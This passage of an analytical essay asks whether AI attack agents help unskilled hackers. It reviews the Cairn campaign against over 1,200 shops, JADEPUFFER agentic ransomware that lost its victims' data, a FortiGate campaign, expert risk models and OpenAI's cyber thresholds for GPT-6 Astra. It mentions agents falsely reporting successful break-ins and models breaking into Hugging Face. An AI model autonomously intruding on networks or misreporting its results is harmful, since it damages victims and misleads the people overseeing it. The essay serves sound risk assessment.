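This incident provides almost no evidence about unskilled attackers, because the Commission hasn't said who was responsible. The attacker may have been skilled. The FBI had warned a week earlier that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, also describe attempts by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, to use Artex to reach other software companies through their suppliers.

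It is also doubtful that Artex was necessary. Attackers had already breached the Commission in January and March 2026, before Artex existed. They may have been more skilled than the October attacker, so the earlier breaches don't show that the October attacker could have succeeded without Artex. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that tools like Artex let attackers find and exploit flaws "with less skill than ever before". This may be true in general, but no public information about the Commission's attacker supports it.

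### A campaign against 1,200 websites

Much more is known about a campaign that used Cairn, an open-source platform for solving problems with AI agents. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for copies of Cairn that their owners had accidentally left public. From about 2 October 2026 he found roughly two dozen that people were using maliciously, and he could watch the attacks as they happened. Raphael Satter of Reuters describes the attacks in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

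The busiest operator was a Chinese speaker who began on 25 September and used agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or $50 per success.

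About one attempt in twelve succeeded, and each attempt cost roughly $4. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours. At that pace, an expert working eight hours a day would have had time for only seven sites in those three weeks. An expert might well be quicker, but would have needed a success about every 100 minutes to match the agents. The campaign therefore shows a large increase in how many targets one person can attack, whatever that person's skill.

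Some of the agents' work was also sophisticated. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for related systems. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting in through one of them. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, said, "It's not script kiddie stuff." An ordinary planner would have needed a ready-made action to do the same.

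But Fagerland was describing the agents' skill, and the operator's skill is much harder to judge. The operator had to install Cairn, arrange access to AI models, choose the targets and name some preferred tactics. A determined beginner could perhaps have done this with help from a chatbot. The operator also left the controls open to strangers, a bad mistake that may suggest inexperience, though skilled people are careless too. Without the agents, a beginner would have been very unlikely to find the indirect route that impressed Fagerland, but an expert might have found it.

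The harm is also uncertain, because Reuters couldn't establish how much data the intruder took. Deere said it had no indication of access to sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the hack had affected only a standalone product support site. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. The engine maker Cummins said it was investigating a report about a site that an outside supplier ran for it. The other companies on the list didn't reply. For most of the 100, the evidence is the hacker's own Cairn records, and agents sometimes falsely report success.

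The agents had broken into fewer than one in ten of the sites they tried. Some of the other sites probably had good defences, but the campaign was recent and some attempts may not have finished.

Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three separate attackers misused Cairn. One of the operators Fagerland watched stole a large amount of credit card data. Another tried to make the agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

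*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes a different Cairn campaign, in which Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations. That is at most 53%, compared with about 8% in the campaign against online shops. These attackers may have chosen their targets more carefully or given the agents better directions, and the investigators may have counted success differently. So neither figure is a reliable guide to Cairn's general success rate or to how a novice would do with it.

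### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced that it had found the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by an AI agent, and named the attacker JADEPUFFER. The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent explored the target, stole login details, spread to other machines and destroyed data without a person steering it.

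Early coverage mostly repeated this description. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) described an attack that an agent planned and executed with no human directing it. Muncaster (2026) more cautiously presented this as a claim in the headline *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*. In August, two of Sysdig's researchers discussed the case on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *JADEPUFFER* (2026). By then it was described as "one of the first documented cases", with the agent under "the direction of a threat actor".

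These accounts are compatible if a person chose the goal and the agent worked out the steps. That would still be impressive automation, but "no human directing it" would be an exaggeration, and the person could have been anyone from a beginner to an experienced extortionist.

The agent's main mistake may be more informative. Cawley (2026) reports in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* that the attack lost the data it had encrypted. A victim who knows the data is gone has little reason to pay a ransom, and one who pays without knowing gets nothing back. A careful professional would probably have tested recovery first.

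JADEPUFFER is therefore better evidence that an agent can complete a destructive attack than that it can run a profitable crime. The mistake wouldn't matter to an attacker who only wants to cause damage, and it makes the attack worse for the victim, who can't recover the data by paying.

### The attacker who moved on to easier targets

The best evidence about an attacker with limited skill comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign between 11 January and 18 February 2026 in which a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries. Companies use these devices to protect their networks and let staff connect remotely.

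This attacker used several commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, instead of relying on a ready-made framework like Artex. The case is still relevant to the claim about planners because AI chose many of the steps. Amazon judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. The attacker could run standard attack tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't adapt exploits, fix failed ones or improvise.

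The attacker got into the FortiGate devices through management pages that the owners had left reachable from the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. This required no flaw in the FortiGate software. The attacker then took over the central account systems of several organisations and targeted their backups. Amazon regards this as possible preparation for ransomware but doesn't report that any followed.

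The attacker did far worse against better defences. AWS found that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to their own notes, the attacker repeatedly failed because victims had installed updates or closed off the services they wanted to reach. After entering one organisation, the attacker concluded that its important systems were "well-protected". When they met resistance, they moved on to other targets.

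This fits the argument that working defences limit misuse, although the attacker still compromised hundreds of devices. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network didn't match them. In the Cairn campaign eight months later, agents handled at least one such setback themselves. The campaigns had different targets and operators, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that recovering from failure depends less on the operator when an agent carries out the attack.

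Most of the cases involving banned AI accounts lacked either a clearly unskilled attacker or confirmed victims. The FortiGate campaign comes closer to having both, but its attacker could already run attack tools and so wasn't a complete novice. Amazon also found that some of the AI-written plans cited academic research on AI attack agents, which suggests the attacker was following the field.

The AI's contribution probably varied by stage. Trying common passwords on exposed devices is an old method, and an unskilled attacker with ready-made software could have done at least some of it. Sorting through hundreds of stolen configurations and deciding what to do inside each network takes more knowledge, so AI probably helped more there. Amazon thinks a campaign of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but nobody can test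 it by rerunning the campaign without AI.

### Greater reach and greater skill

The expected number of break-ins is roughly

$$\text{break-ins} = N \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of targets an attacker tries and $p$ is the average chance of success against each. Greater reach means a larger $N$. Greater skill means a larger $p$ against the same targets, especially well-defended ones.

There is strong evidence that AI has increased attackers' reach. The security company CrowdStrike reports that one group used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 11 days, about 18 a day (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). That figure counts targets, so it doesn't show how many the group breached. Attackers may also be able to keep extending their reach at little cost. Amazon has seen attackers use Artex to steal access to AI models and then use that access to power further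 attacks, so somebody else pays for the AI.

Attackers can also reach many victims without AI. Sabin describes an unknown group that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI, through a service they all used. An attacker who finds a weak supplier can reach all its customers without running an agent against each one. But finding that supplier takes skill or luck, while a framework can work through a list of targets.

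The evidence about skill is more mixed. The FortiGate attacker reached hundreds of devices but still failed against good defences, so AI increased their reach much more than their skill. The agents in the Cairn campaign showed some skill of their own, which in principle anyone running them could have used. The FBI warned that some Artex intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That is evidence of speed, but state hackers may have carried out the fastest intrusions.

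The NCSC also separates the two effects in its statements. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Earlier in 2026, The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned about "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" using AI to uncover flaws. His warning was about finding hidden flaws, where expertise probably still matters more than it does in exploiting familiar ones.

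For a novice who will accept any victim, though, greater reach can do much of the work of greater skill. Suppose a novice has a one in a thousand chance of breaking into each website. After trying ten sites by hand, the novice has about a 1% chance of at least one success. With a framework that tries 1,200 different sites and is no better at any of them, the chance rises to

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

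or 70%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is more reasonable for separate companies than for repeated attacks on the same one. The novice's skill hasn't changed, and neither has the quality of the attack, but somebody who would almost certainly have failed now probably succeeds. So "only" increasing reach can still create new successful attackers. It would do little for a novice who wanted to break into one particular company.

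Noisy attacks can still succeed. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that autonomous attacks create a lot of suspicious activity, but that criminals who want money may only need to steal something valuable before defenders stop them. An attacker with 1,200 targets also doesn't need to succeed against most of them.

### Why incidents can't give a rate of uplift

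A single confirmed case of agents breaking into a real company after a short instruction would show that real networks don't always stop them. But uplift depends on how often novices succeed with a framework and how often they succeed without one. Incident reports rarely provide even the first figure, because most failed attacks never become incidents.

Suppose investigators learn of 100 successful intrusions, each by a different novice using a framework. Each of these three invented situations would produce that total.

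| Novices who tried with a framework | Success rate with it | Success rate of similar novices without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 2% | +18 points |
| 500 | 20% | 20% | None |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2% | −1 point |

In the last row, the framework makes novices slightly worse. It still produces 100 alarming incidents, because so many people tried it.

Investigators also have to recognise that an attacker used a framework. Happe and colleagues point out that AI agents make this harder because their choices are unpredictable. However, noise makes them easier to find, which can inflate the share of known incidents that involve frameworks. If attackers carried out equal numbers of framework and manual attacks, and defenders noticed 60% of the framework attacks and 20% of the manual ones, framework attacks would make up three quarters of known incidents.

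Better detection could also explain part of a rise over time, as with the accounts Anthropic banned, because companies and governments have published the signs of Artex's use. Criminals who already attacked companies by hand may also have switched to the new software. Both would contribute to the NCSC's "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks even if there were no new attackers. A real increase still seems likely, because the agency and several companies noticed it at about the same time, and Hultquist says firms that respond to break-ins are turning cases away. But those firms' workload doesn't show whether the extra attacks come from beginners.

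Many of the accounts come from companies that benefit from alarm. Wiz, which employs McCarthy and Ramati, sells cloud security, and the two describe "explosive growth" in successful agentic attacks over three weeks. Sysdig, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne sell protection too. Their findings could still be true, since these companies also have the best view of attacks, but their commercial interest is a good reason to give more weight to cases with outside confirmation. Reuters independently identified and contacted the Cairn victims, which makes that campaign more convincing than a company's summary of unnamed customers.

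Victims have the opposite incentive. The Commission confirmed the attack on its systems four weeks after detecting it, once the press had reported it, and Regnier explained that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. Other organisations may never disclose an attack or may not notice it. In Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), the Associated Press calls it the first attack with an AI tool that the EU has reported, but the EU may have suffered earlier ones.

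The attackers described in most detail are probably unusual as well. Amazon learned so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. Fagerland could watch the Cairn operators only because they had left their controls exposed. If careless attackers tend to be less skilled, public case studies will overrepresent unskilled attackers and mostly miss experts who use the same frameworks carefully.

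Exposed records are still the most promising source for a better estimate, because they can include failures. With complete records from all two dozen copies of Cairn, researchers could count the attempts and successes on each one and look for signs of what its operator already knew. Even if beginners did nearly as well as experts, calculating the uplift would require knowing how those beginners would have done without Cairn.

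## How risk models and company thresholds turn evidence into judgements

AI companies and governments have to decide whether to release a model, or how much to spend on defence, long before anyone can count the novices it has helped. Some researchers combine the evidence in a risk model, which estimates harm in money. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before stricter safeguards apply.

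### Why a success rate isn't enough

The success rate is only one of four factors that determine how much harm attackers do:

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times a \times p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the average damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000. That gives 20 successes and $1 million of harm. A new tool doubles the number of attackers, raises the attempts per attacker to 15, and raises the success rate to 3%. That gives 90 successes and $4.5 million of harm, which is 4.5 times the original total even though no single factor more than doubled.

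Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four numbers could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from about $280,000 to $72 million. Independent errors partly cancel, so the result would more typically be off by a factor of about four than by the worst case of 16. But if all the estimates come from one person who is too worried about AI, the errors probably push the result in the same direction.

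The example also assumes that newcomers succeed as often as established attackers. If the original 100 attackers succeed 3% of the time and the 100 newcomers only 1%, the total is 60 successes and $3 million. A trial like RAND's can help estimate the newcomers' success rate, but not how many newcomers there will be, because that depends on how many people want to attack someone.

### Nine attack scenarios

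In December 2025, Murray and colleagues used this formula to model nine kinds of attack. They graded attackers on an existing five-level scale of operational capacity, from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states).

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud |
| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords; stealing login details and selling them |
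| OC3 | Flooding services with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| OC5 | Espionage |

The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the number in which it raised the risk is weak evidence about cybercrime in general.

Murray and colleagues also removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. If AI did make such an attack possible for a hobbyist, it would be the clearest example of an unskilled person becoming more capable, and their study would miss it. They recognise the difficulty. If no script kiddies attack uranium plants today, the starting number is zero, so it is impossible to estimate a relative change, and somebody would have to guess the absolute number of future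 attackers.

For each scenario, the modellers first estimated a baseline, which was the harm they would expect if attackers had no AI or none that helped. They used crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from the previous two or three years. One specialist reviewed each model. They divided each attack into its essential steps, using the tactics in ATT&CK, and multiplied together the chances of success at each step, though data on those chances are scarce.

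The researchers then used two benchmarks to connect these numbers to what AI can do. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. The estimators had to imagine an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and say how that would change each factor in the formula.

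The weakest step in the method is estimating real attacks from benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect these scores to the success rate of real attacks, let alone to the number of people who attempt them, so they had to rely on opinion.

### Human experts and simulated ones

They collected opinions through a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

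This is slow because a single scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty needs 50 such answers from each expert in each round. The nine experts therefore assessed only ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. All the study's results for low-skill attackers come from these simulated experts.

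The human and simulated experts both assessed the small-firm ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

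The disagreement is at least partly mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no upper limit. It is still a serious problem for the claim about unskilled attackers, which is largely about how many attackers there are.

Neither group was entirely reliable. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. One human gave an estimate a third as large as the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but one model played all five, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates were accurate.

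The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times shows how likely different totals are. Because each run uses only one expert, a pessimist's high guesses are multiplied together instead of being offset by another expert's low ones.

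### Results for low-skill attackers

With the best AI of October 2025, the models estimated more harm than in the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by OC1 attackers. The simulated experts attributed this to AI already being able to write personalised emails and research their recipients.

Phishing and OC2 data theft also had the largest increases in the number of attacks. In the data theft scenario, attackers caused more harm with AI, but each attack was no more likely to succeed.

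The phishing result is weak evidence about attack planners. An amateur in that scenario deceives somebody by email and doesn't have to evade a network's defences or move between machines, so a planner would have little to do. Neither benchmark tests deception, so the study's largest effect depends on guessing how well an AI writes fraudulent emails from how well it solves hacking challenges. Murray and colleagues list the lack of a suitable benchmark as a limitation of the study.

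Across all nine scenarios, AI didn't consistently help low-skill attackers more than high-skill ones, or the reverse. The uncertainty was large and grew with the AI's ability. In the scenario that humans assessed, a few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI apparently reduced the harm. The simulated experts thought that the tools of 2025 could mislead or slow down a capable attacker. But part of the reduction probably comes from the way they expressed uncertainty. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the study calculates the mean $\mu$ from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

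$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 2 to 198, with a mean of 40. A simulated expert then expects AI to raise the most likely value to 12, but gives a much narrower range of 6 to 24, so the mean drops to 13. The modelled value therefore falls by two thirds even though the expert predicted an increase. Murray and colleagues noticed this effect in several scenarios, including both OC2 scenarios, so the study may understate how much AI helps fairly unskilled attackers.

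Other choices push the estimates up. The models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. If safeguards kept half the attackers from using the AI, the extra harm would fall by roughly half.

The study is also a poor test of planning in particular. Murray and colleagues write that AI may help attackers choose their next steps, and that some benchmark tasks require choosing them, but they leave more specific tests of this ability to future work. AI has also improved greatly since October 2025. The study's other setting, in which an AI can solve every task in both benchmarks, is probably closer to the present. That setting produced higher estimates of harm, and the human experts were least certain about it.

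Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that experts could find which numbers they disagree about. This seems worthwhile, since two people who disagree about "the risk from novices" may agree on the success rate and differ only over how many novices would try.

### The cost of the hardest stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed judging an AI model by how much it reduces the cost of an attack, especially at the attack's bottlenecks. This method doesn't require an estimate of the number of criminals.

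Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of ordinary goods. Their method would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack. To find the costly stages, they used records of real break-ins and asked experts to compare the stages' costs. Evaluators would then test a model on those stages and combine the savings for attackers into a "cost differential score".

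An invented attack shows how the result can differ from a count of solved challenges.

| Stage | Cost without AI | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Finding a way in | $18,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| Searching the stolen files | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $18,000 | $11,000 |

Model B saves the attacker 45% of the cost by helping with the most expensive stage, while model A saves only 10%. A test that counts completed stages would still rank A as more dangerous, because A completes two of the three stages by itself and B completes none.

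Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 11 (22%), with 6 from the 10 easiest and 5 from the other 40. The score counts each solved challenge equally, though one of the harder ones might save a real attacker more time than all six easy ones. They concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and at larger scale. That was a reasonable conclusion about an early 2025 model, but it has little bearing on today's agents.

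The cost approach fits professional attackers better than novices. Experts estimated the cost of each stage, and a step that takes an expert ten minutes may stop a beginner. Cutting the cost of finding a way in from $18,000 to $9,000 doesn't help someone who can't do even half the work, unless they can pay somebody else to do it. The basket may also lean towards experts, since one of its sources covers the use of Gemini by known groups of sophisticated attackers.

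One proposed measure does address novices. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging how much knowledge an attacker still needs by how complex the prompts have to be. If a plain request works as well as a specialist's detailed instructions, the model has removed most of the knowledge barrier at that stage of the attack, even if the computing is expensive. Evaluators could test this cheaply by giving the same model both kinds of prompt.

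### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

A company threshold is usually a promise to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in tests. Murray and colleagues object that this approach never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

OpenAI has published two documents of this kind. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which draws partly on similar policies at Anthropic and Meta, has two levels for cyber security. A "High" model needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model needs them even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

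OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework has three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical levels.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods |
| High, and Tier 2 | Removes obstacles to attacking at scale, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
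| Critical, and Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |

None of the cyber levels mentions novices; the closest is Tier 2, which refers to a substantial benefit for "small organizations". By contrast, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cyber security, a model can help a beginner with a known method and still be in Tier 1.

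OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists lower barriers to entry among the ways AI could enable large-scale attacks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an outcome can count as new if the type of attacker involved couldn't have achieved it before, which would include a novice doing what only experts used to do.

OpenAI probably has no separate threshold for novices mainly because of the scale of harm it is trying to prevent. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The other document's examples of severe harm start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If each break-in caused $50,000 of damage, novices would need 20,000 of them to reach $1 billion, and those would normally be separate incidents. A tool could therefore produce many new small-time criminals without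 reaching the level of harm these documents are meant to address.

The upper levels describe expert abilities, but they would also matter to novices, because AISI's range results already include agents that took over a network after receiving only an objective. A model at these levels could make both experts and novices more dangerous, unless safeguards stop novices from using it.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

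OpenAI recently applied these thresholds to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's evidence combined benchmarks with tests run by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, it also found and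 exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

This is strong evidence of expert-level ability. It includes no novices, and didn't need to, because the Critical definition doesn't depend on who uses the model.

It is less clear that the evidence meets every part of the definition. The first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few pieces of software. OpenAI seems to have been cautious. Similarly, the *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

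OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), two days after the determination and less than four weeks after the first warning. A Critical rating therefore didn't keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, held back its larger runs for longer, strengthened its protections against misuse, and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. It judged that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

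The rating affected novices mostly through the safeguards that followed it. The public model was more capable than its predecessor but also refused more requests for harmful cyber help. Whether novices ended up with more or less useful help depends on which change was larger, and OpenAI's determination doesn't cover that.

### Vague wording and self-assessment

Phrases like "reasonably hardened" leave a lot of room for interpretation. A company network might have security software on every machine but be three months behind on updates. Two assessors could disagree about whether that network is reasonably hardened, and therefore about whether a model that took it over had reached the High level.

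OpenAI's descriptions of a High model also vary. In a post about preparing for more capable models, OpenAI said that a High model could be one that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to automating attacks, which is a harder test than assisting with them. A chatbot that gives an expert good advice might meaningfully assist with an attack without being able to automate one.

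OpenAI defends flexible wording on the grounds that no single test can settle whether a model has reached a threshold. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, some benchmarks can rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it. Better prompts or supporting software may also reveal abilities that the first tests missed, so OpenAI treats early results as a minimum. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on expert testing and outside evaluations.

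Flexible wording has some merit. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a perfect score on ExploitBench, the definition would have depended on a test whose answers the model might have seen. But flexible wording also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken its promise. A workable compromise would be to keep the broad definition and publish, before testing begins, the results that would count as reaching it. OpenAI says it sets indicative performance levels in advance, and outsiders could more easily hold the company to those levels if they were public.

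The thresholds can also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The timing looks suspicious, because OpenAI had warned 11 days earlier that Astra might be Critical. But the other steps it announced the same day were stricter, including mandatory use of a new kind of monitoring when training its most capable models, which requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's concerns to the Astra results and to the incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

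OpenAI also judges its own models. A group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. All of these people work for or govern a company that earns money by releasing models.

OpenAI has responded by inviting more outside scrutiny. In August it promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports giving public institutions the means to evaluate models before release. In November OpenAI began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its work from inside the company.

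These are real concessions, but they answer only part of the criticism. The embedded assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring; they don't decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. An outside evaluation also constrains the company only if a bad result can stop a release, and under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI still decides whether to release.

More independent assessors wouldn't produce a judgement about novices as long as the thresholds don't require one. OpenAI could adapt its biology threshold to test whether a model gives people with basic technical knowledge meaningful help in breaking into ordinary networks, compared with the tools of 2021. That would take a trial with human participants. RAND needed about four months just to run its participants through the challenges, while OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a public release in 27 days.
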